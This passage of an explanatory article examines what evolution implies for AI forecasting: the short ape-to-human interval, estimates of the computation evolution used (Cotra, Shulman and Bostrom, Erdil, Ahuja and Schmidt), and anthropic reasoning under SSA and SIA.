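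Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, supports this with the mathematics of natural selection. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage *s*, meaning they leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as average. It has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and if it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

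The 6 million years since the chimpanzee split contain about 240,000 such generations. Independent mutations can spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only when an earlier one is already common can't spread until then. Even if every mutation appeared as soon as it was useful, there was time for only about 270 dependent changes in sequence if each gave a 3% advantage, or about 90 if each gave a 1% advantage. Evolution therefore had little time to build an intricate new organ from scratch. Human brain anatomy is consistent with this. Overall, it is much like a chimpanzee's, with a larger prefrontal cortex and many smaller adjustments.

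The number of genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees is less informative, because most of the tens of millions of DNA letters that differ probably have little or no effect. The relevant numbers are how many changes improved the brain and how many of those depended on one another.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms for processing information in the brain, not to brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlargement had been enough, the change would probably have taken less time. On this view, evolution made many improvements during the interval to a design that already worked.

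Yudkowsky then applies the argument to AI. Suppose engineers took eighty years to build AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us. He admits that the early stages could be much easier for engineers than for evolution and the last stage only slightly easier, but he sees no evidence for that pattern.

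The example assumes that the engineers have built something like a *Homo erectus* brain. If they matched its performance on many tasks by some other method, the last stage could still be long. Yudkowsky says that if this stage did take ninety years, he would infer that they had used another method. Current AI is closer to this second case, so the short interval is hard to apply to it.

Selection on the brain may also have grown much stronger. Yudkowsky considers that it may have been a thousand times stronger over the last 1.8 million years than before, which would allow much more improvement in the same time. Stronger selection would still leave the limit on changes that depend on one another. The short interval is therefore reasonable evidence against a deep new mechanism, but much weaker evidence that the total improvement was small.

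### Christiano's reply

Some people also use the interval to predict how AI will progress. They argue that human abilities grew very quickly after a long period of slow change, so AI may do the same. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that produced this jump. Ngo (2020) quotes the reply at length and examines it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

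Christiano argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at these things. Even once such abilities appeared, selection acted mainly on individuals, who gained little from passing on their knowledge, while most of the benefit went to the group. Progress tends to be steady on whatever a process is optimizing, but can be abrupt on anything else. AI developers will optimize for usefulness throughout, so Christiano expects it to grow much more steadily than human technological ability did.

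In the discussion of Ngo's post, Rohin Shah compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it unusually fast. The student's ability in algebra seems to jump, but only because the student spent the earlier years on physics, which taught much of what algebra requires.

Christiano's reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that a modest set of changes separates apes from humans. He argues against inferring a sudden jump in engineering from a sudden jump in evolution. His argument also weakens the case for judging an ability's difficulty by how long it took to evolve. If there was little selection for technological ability for hundreds of millions of years, most of that time is weak evidence of how hard the ability is to produce.

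Ngo finds the reply plausible but unproven, and considers other reasons why animals lack advanced culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal that can't copy skills accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about 20. So a small improvement in copying could greatly increase the value of culture, even if selection had favoured culture all along. Ngo very roughly estimates a 45% chance that weak selection is the main explanation, 40% that culture was not useful enough, and 15% that it was too complex for animals with lesser abilities to acquire.

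AI developers may also miss simple improvements for long periods, as Ngo thinks they did when the field neglected neural networks after a critical book in 1969. They may train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. Progress in those abilities could then be abrupt for much the same reason as in evolution.

Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, points to another feature of evolution that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and the next generation starts again. Cumulative culture removed this severe handicap, which may explain part of the human jump. AI developers have no equivalent handicap to remove, because they do not discard everything a model has learned after each small change to its design.

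### What else sets the pace of evolution

Natural selection acts over generations, so measuring evolutionary time in years can be misleading. If our ancestors averaged one year per generation over an early stretch of 500 million years, and 25 years per generation over the last 6 million, the early stretch would be about 80 times as long in years but about 2,000 times as long in generations. Real generation times varied far more than in this example.

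Population size affects how often a useful mutation appears. Suppose a mutation that improves memory gives its carriers a 3% advantage and arises once in every 100 million copies of the relevant DNA. In a population of 10,000 people, each with two copies, it appears about once every 5,000 generations. Each appearance has only about a 6% chance of spreading, so the expected wait for one that spreads is about 83,000 generations, or 2 million years. In a population of 500,000, the expected wait for the same mutation, with the same effect on the brain, is about 42,000 years.

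Weak selection can also lengthen the wait. If better memory gave an advantage of only 0.3%, the expected wait in the smaller population would rise to about 20 million years, longer than the whole interval between apes and humans. Yudkowsky notes that when the advantage of each step becomes small enough, the ability may never evolve. A long delay can therefore mean that an ability would have helped the animals that lacked it only a little.

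The human brain also uses a lot of energy, about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a larger brain would increase an animal's offspring by 2% through better decisions but reduce them by 3% because of the extra food it needs. Selection will keep the brain small. If a new source of food cuts the 3% loss to 1%, selection will favour the larger brain, although it is no easier to design than before. Someone who knew only the dates might mistake this for a hard problem that evolution suddenly solved. The brain's energy use does provide some useful evidence, however. Yudkowsky argues that because our ancestors' brains grew despite the extra energy they needed, additional intelligence must have continued to bring substantial benefits.

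Conditions on Earth may also have delayed evolution in ways that engineers do not have to repeat. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, and the atmosphere contained little of it for most of Earth's history. Mammals remained mostly small until the dinosaurs went extinct about 66 million years ago.

Most of these factors make elapsed time an overestimate of difficulty. A period of unusually strong selection can make it an underestimate, and so can luck, because observers exist only where evolution succeeded in time.

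### Checking a conversion from evolution to research

Before turning years of evolution into years of research, a forecaster can do the following:

1. Write down what our ancestors could already do at the start of the interval, and check that the AI can do it too.
2. Find out whether selection favoured the ability throughout, and discount any period when it did not, when the ability cost too much energy, or when the environment ruled it out.
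3. Convert the remaining years to generations, and allow for the size of the population.
4. Calculate a rate of exchange from an ability that engineers have already built, and use it to predict how long they took to build another.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that vision took 500 million years to evolve and that engineers took 60 years to build a comparable ability. At that rate, each year of research corresponds to about 8.3 million years of evolution. If abstract reasoning evolved in the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared, engineers should have built it in about 13 days. If it took the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, they should have needed about nine months.

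In fact, programs were proving theorems by 1965, and AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad about 60 years later. The first prediction is too short by a factor of about 1,700 and the second by a factor of about 80. With errors this large, forecasters should not use the rate to predict dates. The relative ages of two abilities may still be weak evidence about which one engineers will build first.

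## Estimating how much computation evolution used

Forecasters can estimate how much computation nervous systems performed during evolution. Unlike a count of years, this estimate accounts for how many animals were alive and how large their brains were. Forecasters usually multiply the length of the period by the number of animals or neurons alive at any one time, and then by the number of operations per second a computer would need to imitate each one.

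The last of these numbers is the hardest to estimate, because animals don't literally perform floating-point operations. Joseph Carlsmith tried several methods for the human brain in a report for the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One scales up from artificial systems that can do the work of some part of the brain. Another calculates the most computation the brain's energy supply would allow. None of the methods directly gives the minimum computation needed to do what the brain does, since the most efficient way to do it may be nothing like the brain's.

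### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted the neurons that a computer would have to simulate, rather than the organisms. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms are alive today but only about 10^19 insects, so a count of organisms would consist almost entirely of creatures without nerves. An evolutionary algorithm also tends to use most of its computation to score candidates. To score a design for a brain, a programmer would probably have to run a simulation in which the brain develops, learns and acts.

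They assumed that each of the 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10^24. This estimate is deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons, although a honeybee has almost a million. They then multiplied by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), which gave 10^25 neurons.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes:

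- Models that treat groups of neurons together need about 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.
- Very simple models of single neurons need about 1,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s.
- Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need roughly 10^9 to 10^10 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom imagined a computer that simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run every neuron a billion times faster than in life. With 10^25 neurons and the most detailed models, which use 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, this takes 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s, the upper end of their published range. The simplest models use 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which brings the total down to 10^34 FLOP/s. The published lower end is 10^31, which would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes of simulated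 time. That figure appears to be a slip, and the range should run from 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

The corrected figure also fits better with Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach 10^31 FLOP/s. That is just about enough for the published lower end, but a thousand times too little for the corrected one.

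All these figures are rates. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the corrected range gives a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is also a total, and it is slightly below the bottom of this range. Comparing it directly with the published range of rates may make it seem near the top.

### Counting worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total from three rounded inputs:

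- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals separated from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down to 10^16.
- **Animals.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any one time. She used 10^21.
- **Computation per animal.** The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, or slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

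Nematodes together therefore perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds they perform 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra bases her estimate on nematodes because there are enough small animals to make up for their small brains. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than nematodes do. The human population was far smaller for almost all of its history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same. She calls the typical animal in this calculation the "average ancestor", though most of those worms were on different branches of the evolutionary tree than ours.

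Including insects as well as nematodes would change the total by little compared with the other uncertainties. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode is about 30 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 10^19 insects would perform about 10^24 FLOP/s if each had 3,000 neurons, and about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s if each had 100,000. Including them would therefore raise the total by about a tenth in the first case and roughly quadruple it in the second.

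Cotra says she did not investigate these inputs thoroughly and may have left out two sources of computation. Cells that came before true neurons may have done some of the relevant processing, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in some fairly simple ways, but did not lower her central estimate to reflect this, partly to make up for such omissions. Her probability distribution for this anchor has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards smaller amounts of computation.

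### A limit from sunlight

Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI forecasting, started from the energy available on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out his calculation. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, nearly all of it from sunlight. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

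*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth's energy budget would then be enough for about 10^47 erasures a year.

Erdil reduced this figure for several reasons:

- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which removes two to three orders of magnitude.
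- Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit, which removes four to five.
- Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution, which removes two to three.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, which removes two.

The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's result corresponds to 11, leaving 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of his reductions would give a total of 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

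Only the correction for temperature follows directly from Landauer's formula. With that correction alone, a billion years of sunlight would supply enough energy for 10^54 bit erasures, or between 10^51 and 10^52 FLOP at Erdil's conversion rate. His figure of 10^45 is therefore a generous estimate that depends on several judgements, and physics does not rule out a higher one.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on the estimate based on the Landauer limit by using the energy efficiency of a human instead. They reasoned that humans get more computation from a joule of energy than the average joule of sunlight produces, so applying human efficiency to all sunlight should still give an upper limit. This limit was 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's. Their best guesses were lower, at about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37 respectively. They suggested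 that forecasters who accept the method replace Cotra's 10^41 with 2 × 10^40.

These figures, which Ahuja and Schmidt published in an unpolished draft, appear to cover only one year of sunlight. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, one year's 4 × 10^24 joules would provide 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to their best guess for the brain, and a billion years would provide 2 × 10^47. Their upper limit using Landauer's principle, 6 × 10^46, is also close to Erdil's starting figure for a single year. Restoring the missing factor of a billion would give a limit about two million times higher than Cotra's, so the revision would no longer lower her estimate.

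That limit is so high because it treats all sunlight as if it powered brains. If plants capture a thousandth of the energy, animals eat a tenth of what plants capture, and nervous systems use a hundredth of what animals eat, the total falls by a factor of a million, to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. The close match with Cotra's figure is partly luck, since either of the last two fractions could be wrong by a factor of ten. But it suggests that her figure is reasonable for the computation in nervous systems.

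Energy limits also apply only to computation that took place on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process on a computer may take more energy than the process itself. For example, a programmer who wants a realistic mountain stream has to calculate its turbulence, which occurs in a real stream without any calculation.

### The cost of a world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argues that anyone who simulates an animal's neurons must also simulate its surroundings, because the neurons respond to what happens there. Training the Go program AlphaGo, for example, requires a computer to keep track of the board as well as the network.

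Sempere gives examples of simulated worlds that need very different amounts of computing power. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere is capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He notes that simulating the rest of the planet would take more. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running a Minecraft machine for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an older computer for simulating the atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29. Even Sempere's supercomputer would perform only about 2 × 10^33 FLOP in that time, less than a ten-millionth of Cotra's total.

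But these machines simulate far less than evolution would need. One copy of Minecraft serves a few players, and a weather model divides the air into blocks much too large to show anything a worm could sense. The computation needed for more detail depends on whether it grows with the area simulated or with the number of animals. Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s, spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. Using that much to simulate the environment in every square metre would only double the total. If each of the 10^21 worms needed the equivalent of its own Minecraft machine, however, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

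Jennifer Lin, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, argues that the simulated brains in a rerun of evolution would need bodies, with senses and some means of acting, or the environment could not select among them. The programmer would also have to let evolution explore a wide enough range of brain designs. Real brains have complicated connections that run in both directions and change during an animal's life, and Lin thinks evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers were using in 2020. If the range is too narrow, a rerun could use as much computation as evolution did and still fail. Lin doesn't expect the environment to be a technological obstacle, given the state of virtual reality, but thinks simulating it could take a significant fraction of the computation.

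The largest estimate comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. The blogger argues that because evolution changes DNA, a true upper bound requires simulating life at the level of molecules. The blogger multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms per person, then by 10^6 to cover other organisms and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary and that one FLOP per atom per second is far too little, because atoms affect one another. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75. The level of detail has no natural limit, since someone could insist on simulating electrons as well. A bound this high is almost useless for forecasting. Evolution is also unlikely to have needed every atom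 in every animal to behave exactly as it did.

Some of this disagreement arises because the estimates are of different quantities. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution actually used from the computation people would need to produce intelligence by an evolution-like process on computers. Cotra's 10^41 is an estimate of the first, at least for nervous systems. The computation needed to simulate an environment is part of the second.

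Sempere suggests settling the second question by finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and then estimating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first part and gave up. They would have had to decide how large the world should be, how finely to model it and which periods of history to skip. A smaller world holds fewer animals and produces fewer mutations. They concluded that each decision replaces a fact about what evolution did with a guess about what it could have done, which defeats the purpose of using evolution as a reference point.

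### How engineers could use less

An environment designed to evolve intelligence could need much less computation than a copy of nature. Shulman and Bostrom note that AI programs often learn in very abstract worlds, such as systems for proving theorems or tournaments of simple games. They think the best environment is unlikely to be the one most like nature, because a designer can reward reasoning and general problem solving instead of fast instincts or sharp eyesight. A short test might also be enough to measure an animal's competence without simulating its whole life. If an hour of testing could replace a year of simulated life, it would cut the computation by a factor of nearly 9,000.

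Researchers are already building simple worlds in which large populations evolve. Mazloumi, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2025) created a simulated ecology whose agents reproduce, mutate, compete and change their surroundings, without explicit rewards or learning objectives. Modern hardware and a new simulator let the researchers use much larger environments and populations than earlier work had, which makes it easier to study which behaviours appear at larger scales. This work is not yet evidence that general intelligence can evolve in a world that takes little compute to simulate, which is the claim the reply to Sempere depends on.

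Engineers could also make the search itself more efficient. Natural populations are as large as their food and habitat allow, and Cotra thinks they were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. An animal's survival also depends heavily on luck, so it is often a poor measure of which brain is better. An engineer could test every candidate under the same controlled conditions. Rare mutations would take longer to appear in a smaller population, though, so engineers might have to raise the mutation rate to get the full reduction in computation.

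Shulman and Bostrom list other kinds of waste that engineers could avoid. In a very dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning, so selection for intelligence is weak. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one. It can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves. An engineer who noticed this could widen the search or provide a series of gradually harder tests.

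Modern AI training departs even further from natural selection. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considers the evolution estimate very conservative because machine learning can improve much faster than natural selection's trial and error. To train a neural network, developers calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors, then adjust all the parameters at once. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Animals with different genes live and reproduce, and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common.

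Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Ahuja and Schmidt. In Cotra's model, the world's animals perform that much computation in about two seconds, during which evolution achieves essentially nothing, whereas GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs. However, the comparison overstates the efficiency of machine learning, because GPT-4 learned from human writing. It shows that engineers with access to such writing can obtain some abilities with far less computation than evolution used, but not how much they would need without it.

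These savings reduce the computation engineers need but don't change the estimate of how much evolution used. Forecasters should keep the two figures separate so that they don't subtract the same saving twice, once when estimating evolution's computation and again when allowing for better algorithms.

### Counting only hominins

The choice of which animals to count can matter more than any of the inputs. The following contrast is this reference's own arithmetic. It counts only hominins, from the split with chimpanzees about 6 million years ago to the present:

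(2 × 10^14 seconds) × (10^5 individuals) × (10^15 FLOP/s each) = 2 × 10^34 FLOP

This is nearly seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's total. The shorter period accounts for less than two of them. The other five come from counting only a small population of hominins, at 10^20 FLOP/s, instead of all the world's nematodes, at 10^25 FLOP/s.

The figure of 10^5 individuals is a rough guess at the average population. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of people before farming at fewer than 10^7. Using 10^7 for the whole period would give 2 × 10^36 FLOP, still almost five orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. Early hominins had brains about a third the size of ours, so 10^15 FLOP/s is slightly too high for them, but this makes little difference. The uncertainty about the brain's computation is much larger. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimates in Carlsmith's review run from 10^12 to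 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At the top of that range, hominins alone would reach about 10^41 FLOP, although assuming that much computation per neuron would raise the figure for other animals too.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hominins only | Brains on the human branch since the chimpanzee split | 2 × 10^34 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, as published | Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 |
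| Cotra | Nervous systems, based on nematodes | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Neurons, based on insects | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Erdil | Sunlight, at the Landauer limit with reductions | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's brain method, over a billion years | Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human brain | 2 × 10^47 |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in living things and their environment | 10^60 |

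One argument for the hominin figure is that selection among hominins shaped the human brain over the last 6 million years, while worms living in that period had very little effect on it. Hominin brains therefore did most of the relevant computation. But the calculation, like any that starts from the chimpanzee split, applies only to AI that already has an ape's abilities.

Counting only the hominin branch also relies on hindsight, because we already know that it led to general intelligence. Someone repeating evolution from the first nervous systems would not know which branch to simulate and might have to simulate many that never produced general intelligence. The total for all animals is the better starting point for estimating how much computation that would take, even though most animals were not on the branch that led to human intelligence.

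## Deciding what our own existence is evidence for

A forecaster who uses an estimate of how much computation evolution used has to decide whether Earth might have been extremely lucky. Under some theories of evidence, our existence shows that evolution almost certainly did not need such luck, while under others it shows very little.

Selection effects in ordinary data are easier to correct. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg gives the example of the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised on where to armour aircraft in the Second World War. Engineers could count bullet holes only on the planes that came back. Wald recommended armour for the places where those planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not returned. An air force knows how many planes it sent out, but nobody knows how many planets have life without intelligence.

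### Two assumptions and one coin

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) treats you as a random draw from a group of actual observers, called your reference class. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) counts your existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine SIA with SSA and call the combination SIA for short.

They compare the two with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates 10 people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The people know the rules but can't see or contact one another, and you are one of them.

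Under SSA, you start with a probability of 1/2 for heads, because everyone is in an unidentified room whichever way the coin landed. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. That was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of 10/1,000 if it landed tails. The odds become 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

Under SIA, you start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails produces 100 times as many people in your situation. Learning your room number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, as it did under SSA, so you end with even odds.

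| | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads after you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

To apply SIA, you multiply the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would have exactly your evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Only observers you can't distinguish from yourself count, which limits how strongly SIA favours easy evolution.

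In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman uses the analogy of a radio show to make SIA more intuitive. The show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should favour tails by 100 to 1. SIA treats existing much like getting the call. A defender of SSA can object that people can notice they weren't called, whereas nobody can notice that they don't exist.

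The two assumptions give the same answer if God repeats the experiment many times. Suppose he tosses the coin 1,000 times in separate places and gets 500 heads. The heads tosses produce 5,000 people and the tails tosses 500,000. All of them exist, so even under SSA you should be about 99% confident that your own toss landed tails. The assumptions give different answers only when there is a single toss and one of the two populations never exists. The difficulty of evolving intelligence is more like a single toss, since the same facts about brains and natural selection presumably apply on every planet.

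### The easy and hard scenarios

If the reference class is intelligent observers, SSA does not change the odds between Shulman and Bostrom's easy and hard scenarios, even though only 1 in 10^1000 living planets produces intelligence in the hard scenario. A forecaster who began at 90% for the easy scenario should therefore stay at 90%. This result is sometimes mistaken for an argument that intelligence is hard to evolve.

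SSA does let a forecaster learn from abilities that observers might not have found on their planet. Suppose that echolocation, the use of sound to locate objects, exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and that both hypotheses start out equally likely. Observing it on Earth favours the 100% hypothesis by 100 to 1. Shulman therefore considers it sensible to infer that echolocation is not extremely hard to evolve, but suspect to infer the same about intelligence.

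Under SIA, the easy scenario gains a factor of up to 10^1000, because it contains about that many times more civilizations. If biologists found evidence that favoured the hard scenario by 10^24 to one, the easy scenario would still be favoured by up to 10^976 to one. Less extreme hypotheses produce smaller but still large shifts. If intelligence evolves on either one living planet in ten or one in a million, SIA favours one in ten by 100,000 to one.

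Shulman calls this almost an a priori argument because its conclusion depends so little on what biologists discover. This independence makes the argument convenient for anyone who wants to show that AI is feasible, but it is also the main reason to distrust it.

### Limits on the SIA result

Our late arrival moves SIA away from the easiest possible evolution and towards an intermediate difficulty. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and such a long wait would be rare if it evolved very easily. Suppose intelligence appears on a planet through a single random event with a constant chance per year. The number of planets whose first civilization appears after about 4.5 billion years is greatest if the average wait is also 4.5 billion years. If the average wait were 4.5 trillion years, there would be about 370 times fewer such planets. If it were 100 million years, there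 would be about 3 × 10^17 times fewer, because almost every planet would have had a civilization much earlier.

We also see no aliens. If civilizations were common and able to spread between stars, one might have colonized Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. One explanation is that intelligence is rare. Another is that intelligence is common, but either interstellar travel is practically impossible or civilizations nearly always destroy themselves before they spread. SIA favours the second explanation because it allows more observers who see an empty sky. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the second explanation a probability of 0.1%, and it implies a million times as many observers like us as the first. After applying SIA, the forecaster should favour the second by about 1,000 to 1.

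Both limits assume that we really live on an old planet in an empty galaxy. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument raises the possibility that advanced civilizations run computer simulations of conscious people, and that people with our experiences are far more numerous inside simulations than outside them. Without SIA, a forecaster who doubts the argument's assumptions can give it little weight, but with SIA, even a small initial probability that such simulations exist can grow into near certainty, because the simulated populations could be so large.

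If we are simulated, the number of observers like us depends mainly on how much computing advanced civilizations can do. That number grows as intelligence evolves more often, but only slightly once civilizations claim a large share of the available resources. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most resources go unclaimed. So even a forecaster who accepts SIA can't assume that one planet's worth of evolution is usually enough to produce intelligence.

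### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković present the best-known objection to SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. They imagine that physicists have narrowed their options to two equally plausible theories. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times more. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to test which is right, but a philosopher tells them not to bother because, by SIA, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

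The physicist Ken Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories began with equal probabilities, but suggests that a theory may deserve a lower initial probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the effect of SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that cosmologists do not prefer small universes in this way. Scientists value simple theories, but a simple theory can describe an enormous universe.

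They also give a second version of the story that Olum's proposal does not cover. In this version, the two theories agree about the size of the universe but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers occupy it. The philosopher bets on the theory with more observers, but an experiment then favors the other theory. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so it reduces his odds only from a trillion to one to about a million to one, and he confidently bets on the same theory again.

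This version is closer to the question about evolution, because the easy and hard scenarios can also describe universes of the same size with different densities of civilizations. If the philosopher's reasoning is foolish, then it is also foolish to rule out the hard scenario using SIA alone.

Defenders of SIA have several replies. The essay *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* points out that SSA also leads to extreme confidence in some cases, so the objection is no reason to prefer SSA. Neal (2006) gives an example in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans, so under SSA with a reference class of all intelligent beings, you should divide the odds that bacteria are intelligent by about 10^21 merely because you are not one of them.

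In his main reply, Neal imagines companions who share all our evidence. He considers a theory, published in 1983, that Earth-like planets form only in a small region of the galaxy. Suppose that region contains a tenth of the stars, and the rival theory that they form everywhere is equally plausible. Neal's companions are intelligent beings, a dozen of whom live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in our sun discover that it has an inhabited planet. This is ten times as likely if Earth-like planets form everywhere, so they favour that theory by 10 to 1.

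Humans who use SIA reach the same answer. Humans who use SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers stay at even odds, because they were bound to find themselves on a planet. These humans and the star-dwellers have the same evidence but disagree, which suggests that one side has made a mistake.

A defender of SSA can restore agreement by putting both groups in one reference class, but then the answer depends on how many star-dwellers there are. Everyone assigns even odds if there are only a dozen per star, but favours the theory that planets form everywhere by 10 to 1 if there are trillions. Neal objects that the number of beings living in stars should be irrelevant to where planets form.

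The argument doesn't prove SSA inconsistent, and someone who accepts this dependence can keep SSA. But the argument makes the philosopher in the second story look less foolish. Neal thinks the original story, where the theories differ in the size of the universe, settles little because nobody has a sound basis for assigning the initial probabilities.

Stuart Armstrong defends SIA by arguing that, if a universe contains no exact duplicates of you, SIA is just ordinary updating on the fact that you exist, and an outside observer who learned of your existence would update in the same way. SIA and SSA disagree mainly about what you learn from existing. Under SIA, you learn that one particular person exists, which would give an outsider reason to favour a universe with many people. Under SSA, you learn only that somebody exists, and an outsider who learned this would have almost no reason to favour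 the larger universe if both universes were certain to contain somebody.

Infinite populations are a separate problem for SIA. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1, whatever astronomers find. In such a universe, the easy and hard scenarios both contain infinitely many civilizations, so the ratio of their totals is undefined and can't be used to update the odds. A defender could restore the factor of 10^1000 by comparing the number of civilizations in equal volumes of space, but this requires an additional rule that isn't part of SIA.

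### The choice of reference class

A different weakness of SSA is that its conclusions depend on the reference class. In God's Coin Toss, the probability of heads rises to 99% only if the class includes people in higher-numbered rooms. If it includes only people in the first ten rooms, everyone in the class has the same evidence whichever way the coin landed, and the probability stays at 1/2.

The choice of reference class also affects what SSA implies about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose the class includes all animals, and every planet with life has about the same number of animals. The share of the class that is intelligent is then roughly 10^1000 times smaller in the hard scenario than in the easy one. Finding that you are intelligent therefore favours the easy scenario by about the same factor as SIA does. So SSA is neutral between the scenarios only if the class excludes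 animals on planets where intelligence never evolved.

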